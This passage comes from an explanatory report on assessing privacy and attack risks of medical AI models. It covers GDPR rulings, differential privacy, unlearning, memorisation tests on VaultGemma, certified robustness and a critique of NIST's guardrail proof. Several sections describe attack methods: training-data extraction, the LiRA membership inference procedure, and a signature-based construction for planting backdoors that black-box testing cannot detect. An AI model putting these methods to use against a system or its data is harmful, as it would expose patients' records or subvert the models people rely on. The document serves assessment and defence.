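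The Hamburg authority also argues that training turns text into general patterns and loses references to particular people. Unlike encryption, training leaves no key that would restore the original data. However, models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. A model assigns a probability to each next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these. Suppose a patient's message, including a phone number, is 40 tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 after the ones before it. The model then produces the whole message with probability $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%, whereas the chance of guessing just a ten-digit number at random is one in ten billion. A model that did this would have to hold information about that particular message, and the patient's data would be exposed even if the rest of the training set couldn't be recovered.

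The authority's legal premise is stronger. In the cases the authority reviews, the EU's Court of Justice treated items such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they serve to point to a person or a person's property. A token such as "ller" doesn't point to anyone, and the authority thinks the learned relations between tokens don't either. That may well be right for nearly all of a model's parameters, but it is hard to accept for the combination that produces one patient's message.

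Finally, the authority discounts extraction attacks. It argues that an output may match the training data by coincidence, and that the attacks fall outside the Court's test, which counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. The attacks require expertise and access to the training data for comparison, and may break German criminal law. The authority acknowledges research in which the queries cost only about $200, but says this figure leaves out the skill and labour. This is a fair point about researchers, who have to prove that a text came from the training set, but somebody who wants a patient's phone number can check it by ringing it. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, in which an ordinary user receives personal data without attacking anything.

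The two authorities also differ over membership inference. The Hamburg authority excludes it in a footnote because it reveals only that a record was probably used in training, not that the model stores it, whereas the EDPB includes it. The EDPB's approach seems clearly better for a classifier trained at a tuberculosis clinic, because a person's presence in the training set is itself the sensitive information.

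The Hamburg position covers only language models, so it doesn't settle anything about the X-ray classifier. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection accepts that training must comply with the GDPR, that patients have rights over a system's inputs and outputs, and that deployers should take measures against extraction. So an assessor who agreed with the whole paper would still need to test the assistant. The main differences concern requests aimed at the model itself and the effect of unlawful training.

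### Personal data for whom?

*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The Court of Justice has since ruled on a similar question in a case that did not involve AI.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, pseudonymised with codes in place of names, without telling the commenters beforehand. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions.

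The Court of Justice of the EU held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every holder (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). If Deloitte could not identify the commenters, the comments passed to Deloitte might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.

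Suppose the hospital sends the company X-rays labelled with codes and keeps the key. The scans are personal data for the hospital, which must tell patients about the transfer, but they might not be personal data for the company. The same reasoning might extend to a model, although the Court did not decide that. The company could compare the classifier's behaviour with the original training records, while a hospital that bought the classifier could not, so the same file might be personal data for the company but not for that hospital. An assessor should at least ask for whom the data or model is anonymous, and record what each holder has that could identify people. The ruling on opinions may also weaken the Hamburg position a little, because patients' messages often contain opinions.

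The GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed, although the European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) strongly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, saying it departed from the Court's case law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Parliament had yet to settle its own position, and a coalition including the French human rights league LDH was still appealing to lawmakers on 19 November, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

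The Council's version would still matter to a hospital. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes new wording on when a person counts as identifiable, and an exception, with added safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI.

### How regulators turn the duty into a test

The French regulator, CNIL, has gone further than the EDPB in explaining what a provider should do. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) asks every provider that trains a model on personal data to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the result. The provider starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorised people's data:

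- names, faces or exact dates of birth in the training data
- rare or duplicated records
- a large number of parameters for the amount of data
- overfitting, which means that the model has learned its training examples too closely
- training without a guarantee such as differential privacy
- successful published attacks on similar models.

One sign can be enough to require an attack test. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients, which makes those patients' records unusual. An attacker might use the prediction scores to learn whether one of them has cancer. The same reasoning would apply to a rare disease in the hospital's X-rays. A model with none of these signs may still not be anonymous.

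CNIL recommends trying easy attacks before harder ones. If one succeeds, the provider may stop and treat every type of data in the training set as extractable, which saves money if the provider is willing to accept that the GDPR applies. A provider can also put a model that is not anonymous inside a system with strong protections and argue that using the system falls outside the GDPR. Its analysis must then always include attacks on the system, and CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to verify the claim. The hospital should ask for the results of those attacks before relying on a statement that "no personal data is stored".

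#### PANAME

Running such attacks takes expertise that many providers lack. In June 2025 CNIL began PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital expertise centre PEReN and a research project led by the computing institute Inria. They planned to spend 18 months building a software library, at least partly open source, for testing whether people can extract or re-identify training data. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, says it is needed because the research is scattered, published code takes a lot of work to use in production, and no common framework exists for coding the tests.

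The first trials were due to run from April to June 2026, and the library was due to be published in the autumn. The application form shows how much a tester may need. Applicants must say whether they can provide the model's outputs, its internal values or its gradients (which show how the error changes as the parameters do). They must also answer questions about shadow models, which are stand-ins for the real model that help a tester learn how a model behaves on data it has and hasn't seen. A hospital that can only send scans to the company's server could not supply most of this.

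CNIL warns that testing a model by trying to extract personal data from it may itself be processing under the GDPR. It accepts scientific research as the purpose of the trials, provided that participants control access, keep records and do not use the results to make decisions about individuals. A commercial assessor cannot assume that this reasoning covers a paid audit, and should agree the legal basis with the client before starting.

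#### The UK regulator and ISO/IEC 27091

In its guidance on AI and data protection under the UK's version of the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says controllers should assess the risks of membership inference and model inversion. Its example of inversion involves a model that recommended doses of a blood-thinning drug. Attackers who knew some demographic facts about patients in the training data could use the model to infer those patients' genetic markers. The ICO's advice includes avoiding overfitting and monitoring queries for suspicious patterns. The guidance is a good source of questions for an assessor, but it doesn't set a success rate at which an attack makes a model unacceptable.

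ISO/IEC 27091 is meant to give organisations of any kind a common way to identify, evaluate and treat privacy risks throughout an AI system's life. This could help an assessor compare a French provider with a British one. It is guidance, so following it would not establish that a lawful basis exists or that a model is anonymous. It was a Draft International Standard in 2025, so anyone who cites it should check ISO's catalogue for a published edition and say which text they used.

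### What erasure means for a trained model

Suppose a patient's old messages helped to train the assistant, and she has a valid claim to have them erased. Deleting them from the training set is straightforward, but it doesn't change the parameters they influenced. On the Hamburg view, her right covers the training set and anything about her in the system's inputs and outputs, but not the parameters. CNIL disagrees. According to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, people must be able to exercise their rights over models that are not anonymous, though this can be difficult.

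The company could add a filter that blocks her name and phone number in replies. This is cheap and quick, but it leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who obtains the model can run it without the filter. Retraining the model without her messages is the most thorough remedy, but it is often very expensive. The company could also try *unlearning*, which adjusts the existing parameters to remove the influence of particular records. Where a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it or the model itself, if that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, regulators can consider whether the model could be retrained. The EDPB also suggests letting people report that a model has memorised their data, with instructions for reproducing the output, so that the controller can try unlearning techniques.

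Retraining provides the standard against which to judge unlearning. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on a dataset $D$, let $z$ be the patient's record, and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

$$U\big(A(D),\, D,\, z\big)\ \text{ has the same distribution as }\ A\big(D\setminus\{z\}\big)$$

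This means that nobody could tell the unlearned model from one trained without the record. The claim covers all the models that training might have produced, but the assessor has only one of them. Inspecting its parameters won't show whether the claim holds, because nobody knows which ones her messages would have changed.

The assessor could instead run a membership inference test on her record. Suppose the test flags 40% of records that really were in the training data (its true-positive rate) and 5% of those that weren't (its false-positive rate). After unlearning, it does not flag hers. If the assessor began with even odds that the record still had an influence like that of an ordinary training record, the probability is now

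$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.95}\approx 0.39$$

It has fallen only from 50% to 39%. A test that misses most real cases can show that erasure failed, but it can hardly confirm that erasure succeeded.

An assessor can verify the unlearning procedure more easily than an individual erasure. Before training, the assessor could plant 1,000 invented patient messages in the data, and later ask the company to unlearn 500 of them. If the test then flags about 5% of those 500, give or take two percentage points, and still flags about 40% of the others, the procedure probably works on messages of that kind, at least against that attack. The company must not be able to recognise the planted messages, or it could treat them with special care. Real messages may be harder to remove than invented ones, for instance because a referral letter elsewhere in the data repeats the same facts.

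If the company retrains, the assessor can rely mostly on records, such as a fingerprint of the dataset before and after the deletion, the training log, and a check that the model now in service is the one described in the log. With the same code, data and random settings, an outsider might be able to repeat the training and get the same parameters, though few could afford to do this for a large model. The assessor should also ask about copies of the earlier version. If the company sold it to twenty other hospitals, the patient's messages may still be influencing their assistants' replies.

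## What can be proved about privacy and resistance to attack

Unlike an attack test, a mathematical proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the assumptions may not match the hospital's situation, so an assessor has to read them as carefully as the result.

### Differential privacy

Suppose the company trains its X-ray classifier on a set of scans, then trains it again without one patient's scan. If both rounds of training would produce any given model with almost the same probability, nobody can learn much about that patient by studying the model the company ends up with.

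Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith turned this idea into a definition in 2006. Let $M$ be the training procedure, let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one unit of data, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The rule also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. *Epsilon* ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more likely one unit of data can make any result. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, about 2.7 when it is 1, and about 2,981 when it is 8. The definition describes the procedure, so an assessor can't determine epsilon from a finished model and needs the training code and records.

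*Delta* ($\delta$) allows for rare failures. A procedure that picks one of $n$ patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$. With 100,000 patients, a delta of 0.00001 would therefore permit this procedure, so a provider should aim for a delta far below $1/n$.

The *unit* is whatever the two datasets differ by, such as one scan, one document or one person. Suppose the guarantee is $\varepsilon=1$ per scan and a patient has eight scans in the data. Removing all of them takes eight one-scan changes, each of which can multiply a probability by up to $e$, so the patient's guarantee is only $\varepsilon=8$. The company could avoid this by making the patient the unit, for example by capping the number of scans per person and adding enough noise to mask that many scans.

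When the same data is used repeatedly, the epsilons add up under a rule called *composition*, so ten analyses at 0.1 have a total epsilon of at most 1. If the company retrains every month on the same scans at $\varepsilon=1$ and releases each version, simple addition gives a total of 12 after a year. More precise methods give a lower total, but an assessor should ask for the total across versions as well as the latest version's epsilon.

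### What the guarantee means for an attacker

A membership inference attack is a rule for saying "this scan was in the training data" when the model looks a certain way. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker says so. If the scan was in the data, the chance of this is the true-positive rate, $\Pr[M(D)\in S]$. If it wasn't, the chance is the false-positive rate, $\Pr[M(D')\in S]$. Putting both into the definition gives

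$$\text{true-positive rate}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

The derivation assumes nothing about how the rule works, so it holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the dataset. With delta near zero, the limits are as follows.

| Epsilon | Most true positives at a 1% false-positive rate | Most true positives at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
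|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

The 99.97% comes from applying the definition with the datasets swapped, because the formula above would give a figure over 100%. At $\varepsilon=8$ the proof rules out very little. An attacker who wrongly concludes that one outsider in 10,000 was in the data might still identify almost a third of the patients who were.

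Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody's scan was in a training set from a tuberculosis clinic. If delta is zero, studying the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the probability can rise to 2.7%, so the attacker learns little. At $\varepsilon=8$ it can rise to 97%.

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. But the limit applies to every patient, including the one with the rarest disease, so it suits the EDPB's person-by-person test for whether a model is anonymous. An attack that beats the limit by more than chance could explain shows that the stated epsilon is wrong.

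The guarantee doesn't stop a model from revealing things about people through general patterns. If a classifier learns that a faint shadow usually means tuberculosis, it can reveal the disease in somebody whose scan was never in the training data. The hospital that infers pregnancies from patients' messages could do so with a model that fully meets the guarantee.

### Training a model privately

The usual method modifies ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters using each example's *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Private training limits what each example can contribute and hides the rest under noise:

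1. Choose a random batch of examples, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately.
3. *Clip* each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and divide by the expected batch size $B$.
5. Adjust the parameters using the result, then repeat.

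In symbols, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping is necessary because one unusual scan could otherwise move the parameters by any amount, and no fixed level of noise could hide that. If $C=1$, clipping scales a gradient of length 20 down to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.8 unchanged. Unusual scans tend to have long gradients, so a private classifier may learn less about the rare diseases that doctors most need help with.

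The formula also shows why private training suits large datasets. The amount of noise added doesn't depend on the number of examples, so dividing by $B$ leaves less noise in the average when batches are larger. With the same $\sigma$ and $C$, a company limited to batches of 500 scans has a thousand times as much noise in its average as one with batches of 500,000.

Finally, software called an *accountant* calculates the total epsilon for a chosen delta. Adding up the epsilons of 100,000 steps would normally give a uselessly large number. The accountant's total is much lower because any given scan is missing from most batches, and because leaks at different steps partly cancel out, so the total grows more slowly than the number of steps.

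All of this depends on correct code. For example, if the code chose batches in a fixed order but calculated epsilon as if they were chosen at random, the reported epsilon would be wrong. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a public software library that covers clipping, noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing. An assessor should generally trust a well-tested library more than code a provider wrote for itself.

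### How to judge a claim of differential privacy

In March 2025, NIST finalised its guide to judging such claims, Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid in which each part depends on those below it. The December 2023 draft (Near and Darais, 2023) puts epsilon at the top and the unit of privacy just beneath it. Further down are the correctness of the algorithms, security, the attacker model, access control and the way the organisation collects data. For example, the classifier's epsilon gives no protection if somebody steals the original scans from a badly protected server.

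Near and Darais consider an epsilon of 1 or less a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. They note that many real systems use values up to 20, and that experiments at the higher end have not always found meaningful protection. They also consider the unit of privacy more important than epsilon in many ways, and recommend the person as the default unit. A provider can report a lower epsilon by changing the unit from patient to scan, without better protecting any patient who has more than one scan.

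A provider can also make epsilon look better by choosing a larger delta. Many accounting methods produce a curve of valid epsilon and delta pairs, and the provider chooses which pair to report. In an example from the draft, the same guarantee can be reported as $\varepsilon=1.45$ with a delta of 0.01, or as $\varepsilon=4.39$ with a delta of $10^{-20}$. Near and Darais therefore ask providers to publish the original parameters, so that others can convert them at a delta they choose themselves.

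*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) examines the 2020 US census, whose published guarantee was $\varepsilon=19.61$ with $\delta=10^{-10}$. That pair alone would not rule out an attack with a true-positive rate of about 33% at a false-positive rate of one in a billion. The full privacy curve can rule out attacks that the single pair does not, but it is harder to interpret and compare.

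Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) point out in *That which we call private* that a tighter mathematical analysis can also lower epsilon, by orders of magnitude, while the actual loss of privacy stays the same. If one company reports $\varepsilon=3$ and another reports $\varepsilon=6$, the second company's model may still be more private, because the first company may only have used a tighter analysis.

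Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted providers to disclose nine kinds of information, including the privacy parameters, the privacy unit, the mechanism and its settings, who holds the raw data, how useful the results are and how the system performs in privacy tests. A provider that says only that its model uses differential privacy discloses none of the nine, since even an epsilon of 1,000 meets the definition.

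Neither the draft guide nor NIST's account of the final version gives a single epsilon for every use. Gary Howarth, a co-author of the guide, told NIST that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model whose weights anyone can download. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start. Developers commonly apply differential privacy only when adapting an existing model, which leaves everything the model learned earlier unprotected.

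*VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report by Google's VaultGemma team, reports a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 examples in each batch. If training drew on all 13 trillion tokens in the dataset, each example had a chance of roughly one in 25,000 of entering a given batch, which helps explain how the privacy loss could stay so small over so many steps.

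The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain part of a long document or several short ones. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They say that protecting each user would be better where a provider can link data to users. A hospital usually can, because its records are organised by patient.

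The price was a much weaker model. This table gives the scores, in per cent, on three of the benchmarks in Google's report.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

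Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Performance drops most on recalling facts. This is plausible because many facts appear only a few times in the training data, and the method is designed to limit what a model learns from a single example.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a private model tends to make things up about what it hasn't learned, rather than say less. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used an automated checker to measure the share of claims that the real article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, which is private, and 50.4% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size. These two models differ in more than privacy, but their training data is unlikely to explain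 the gap, because Gemma 2, which had the same training data as VaultGemma but twice the parameters, scored 50.3%.

Ramesh and colleagues also adapted an existing model, GPT-J, to new articles with and without differential privacy. On articles about AI products, 37.7% of the model's claims were supported without differential privacy, 33.8% at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% for the model before adaptation, though the difference could be due to chance. They attribute the decline under differential privacy to noise, which flattens the model's predictions and makes wrong words more likely relative to the right one. In a separate experiment, GPT-2 learned none of the invented facts it was trained on at $\varepsilon=13$ or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data.

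This is a reason for the hospital not to rely on a privately trained assistant's memory for its opening hours or dosage rules. The assistant could look them up instead. Private adaptation made no significant difference to GPT-J's accuracy on topics it had already learned, but it does not protect any personal data in the original training data.

#### The text that VaultGemma did reproduce

Google took about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma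 2 and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

These results don't contradict the guarantee. If a passage appears in five sequences, the epsilon for the passage as a whole is up to 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Google's report says that repeated sequences count as separate units and sampling could repeat a document up to seven times. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not tell how often it contained each passage.

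They also tried 200 simple prompts asking for contact details, and in two cases the answer matched a real person. They don't present this as proof of memorisation, and 200 prompts are too few to estimate a rate.

A patient's phone number may appear in dozens of letters. A provider could truthfully claim $\varepsilon=2$ per document for an assistant that still recites the number. Before relying on such a guarantee, an assessor can count how often identifying details recur in the training data.

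### Techniques that protect data during computation

Providers often list other privacy techniques alongside differential privacy. Most of them control who can see data while a computation runs but don't limit what the finished model reveals.

In *federated learning*, several hospitals can train one model without pooling their scans. Each hospital computes an update on its own computers and sends only the update to a central server. The update can still reveal training data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from gradients alone.

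*Secure aggregation* hides each participant's update from the server. Suppose hospital A's update is 5 and hospital B's is 7, and they secretly agree on the random number 62. A sends $5+62=67$ and B sends $7-62=-55$. The server adds them and gets 12, the correct total, without learning either update. But hospital A can subtract its own 5 from the total and learn B's 7, so the method needs many participants who don't collude. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to spot, because the server cannot inspect individual updates.

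*Homomorphic encryption* allows calculation on encrypted data. For example, a hospital can encrypt a scan and send it to a company, which runs its classifier on the scan without being able to read it. Only the hospital can decrypt the answer. This is still slow for large models, and it doesn't protect the classifier against adversarial examples, which work just as well when encrypted.

*Trusted hardware* keeps data in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It can also produce a signed statement of which program is running. An assessor can use this statement to check that the program the hospital uses is the one somebody tested.

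*Synthetic data* consists of invented records that resemble real ones. A generator trained on real patients' records produces them, and it may copy an unusual patient's record almost exactly. Synthetic data has a provable privacy guarantee only if the company trained the generator with differential privacy or something equivalent.

| Technique | Threat it stops | Threats it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
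| Federated learning | One organisation collecting everybody's raw records | Reconstruction from updates, leaks from the finished model, poisoned updates |
| Secure aggregation | A server reading one participant's update | Leaks from the total and the finished model, poisoned updates |
| Homomorphic encryption | The company that runs the computation reading the data | Inference from decrypted answers, evasion |
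| Trusted hardware | The machine's operator reading data in use | Flaws in the hardware, leaks through permitted outputs |
| Synthetic data | Recipients getting the real dataset | Copies of unusual records, membership inference |

A provider can combine these methods with differential privacy. Hospitals could, for instance, add noise to their updates and sum them using secure aggregation. The assessor should match each technique to a named attacker. Federated learning is relevant to concerns about a central server that holds every scan, but not to concerns about a stranger who queries the finished classifier.

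### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with almost any classifier. To classify a scan, a hospital would run the classifier on many copies of it, each with different random noise added to its pixels, and take the most common answer.

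Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives the commonest answer on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

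The formula comes from the worst case for the underlying classifier. Among all classifiers that give the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies, the most fragile one changes its answer at a flat boundary. Moving the scan a distance $r$ towards that boundary reduces the 99% to $\Phi(2.33-r/\sigma)$. This stays above one half until $r$ reaches $2.33\,\sigma$, so the most common answer stays the same up to that distance for this classifier, and at least that far for the others.

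Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the hospital has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate would be wrong. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, the certified radius is only about 1.9 at $\sigma=0.5$. Each certificate is therefore statistical and takes a lot of computing.

*Certified accuracy* at a radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. It gives a lower bound on $A(r)$, the model's accuracy under the worst change of size $r$, while attack experiments give an upper bound. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), raised the figure at 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating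 model to remove the noise before classification.

#### What a radius of 1.16 covers

The radius measures the change as a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, a radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to change every pixel by about 0.005, little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. The attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white, which is a change of 1.0, but turning two is a change of 1.41 and exceeds the radius.

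Real attackers have no reason to stay within this limit. Patterned glasses, a sticker, a small mark in the corner of a scan and a slight tilt of the patient all change many pixels by a large amount. Larger noise would increase the radius but also hide the details that a radiologist looks for. The company can truthfully advertise its classifier as certified even if it fails on every one of these changes.

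A certificate also doesn't mean the answer is right. A classifier that confidently misses a tumour can receive a large radius for the wrong answer. The assessor should therefore ask for certified accuracy at a radius linked to a realistic attack, and for ordinary accuracy with the noise switched on.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some proofs establish limits on what an assessor can learn by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that when a customer pays someone else to train a classifier, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that the customer has no practical way of detecting.

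Their general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer builds an ordinary classifier, then adds a component that treats part of each scan as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer; otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. The trainer can alter any scan very slightly so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who can only send scans and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one scan on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

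This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all online security does. It applies to testers with black-box access, but someone who inspected the model's parameters might well notice the extra component.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models, those trained on randomly chosen features of their inputs. The trainer can plant a backdoor in such a model just by choosing the random numbers dishonestly. Even a tester who sees all the parameters and the training data cannot distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, provided that a mathematical problem related to lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe.

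If the trainer is a possible attacker, an assessor who has found no backdoor therefore cannot prove that there is none by running more queries. The proof does not cover every backdoor. The contractor who can only change labels has much less power than the trainer in the proof, and detection programs may catch what he does. The stronger result hasn't been proved for today's large language models, and neither result is evidence that any real company has planted such a backdoor.

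The hospital could still protect itself against a backdoor it cannot detect. It could insist on random numbers that the trainer did not choose, and have somebody repeat the training to check the result. It could also apply randomised smoothing itself. The formula for the radius holds for any underlying classifier, even one with a backdoor, so a trigger within the certified radius could not change the smoothed answer, though a larger one could.

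### The NIST proof on guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST publicised a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that block unwanted requests to an AI system. NIST cited the proof as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously instead of securing them once.

The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

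The main theorem assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify. The argument goes like this:

1. Take a large number $n$, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, but infinitely many prompts that the policy forbids. The statement must therefore be true of some forbidden prompts.
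3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output the prompt.
4. That program would be short. It only needs to contain $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For $n$ equal to a million, $\log_2 n$ is about 20.
5. A program much shorter than $n$ bits would then output a prompt that no such program can output, which is impossible. So the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even where it is true.

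Vassilev's argument doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and that length has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about that program. Vassilev also takes the prompt from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrails have already stopped it.

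The assumptions of Vassilev's theorem don't exclude a filter that refuses every message, which would let no harmful prompt through. Such a filter would be useless to the hospital, but the theorem does not account for usefulness. A convincing proof of impossibility would have to show that no filter can block all the harmful messages and still let the useful ones through.

A further theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. Nobody could ever build or search that list because of its size and the resources required, and Gödel's theorem isn't needed to explain this.

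NIST's practical advice is better supported than the theorem behind it. NIST recommends that red teams constantly look for new attacks, that developers update guardrails in response, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev supports this advice by pointing out that people can express the same harmful request in an enormous number of ways, for instance as a poem, a role-play or a series of innocent questions. He also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. An assessor can recommend all of these measures based on the experiments alone, and should put a date on any conclusion about guardrails.

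Even a sound proof about guardrails would not show that every defence must fail, because some defences don't depend on recognising harmful prompts. For example, a search tool can be restricted so that it opens only the record of the person who wrote the prompt.

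## Experiments that try to get personal data out of models

If a model has no proof of privacy, an assessor has to attack it and measure how much personal data it reveals. A successful attack is solid evidence that the model leaks data, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### How a membership inference test works

The simplest test flags a record as training data if the model's loss, or error, on it is low. This test can be wrong because loss also depends on how easy the record is. For example, a classifier may have a lower loss on a clear scan of a healthy chest that it never trained on than on an odd-looking scan from its training data.

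Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each record against its own history. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, works like this:

1. Train many comparison models on random halves of a large dataset, so that about half of them have trained on any given record.
2. Take each comparison model's confidence $p$ in the record's correct label and convert it to a score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
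3. Find the mean and spread of the scores, separately for the models that trained on the record ("in") and those that didn't ("out").
4. Compute the target model's score $s$ and ask which group it fits better.

The result is the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

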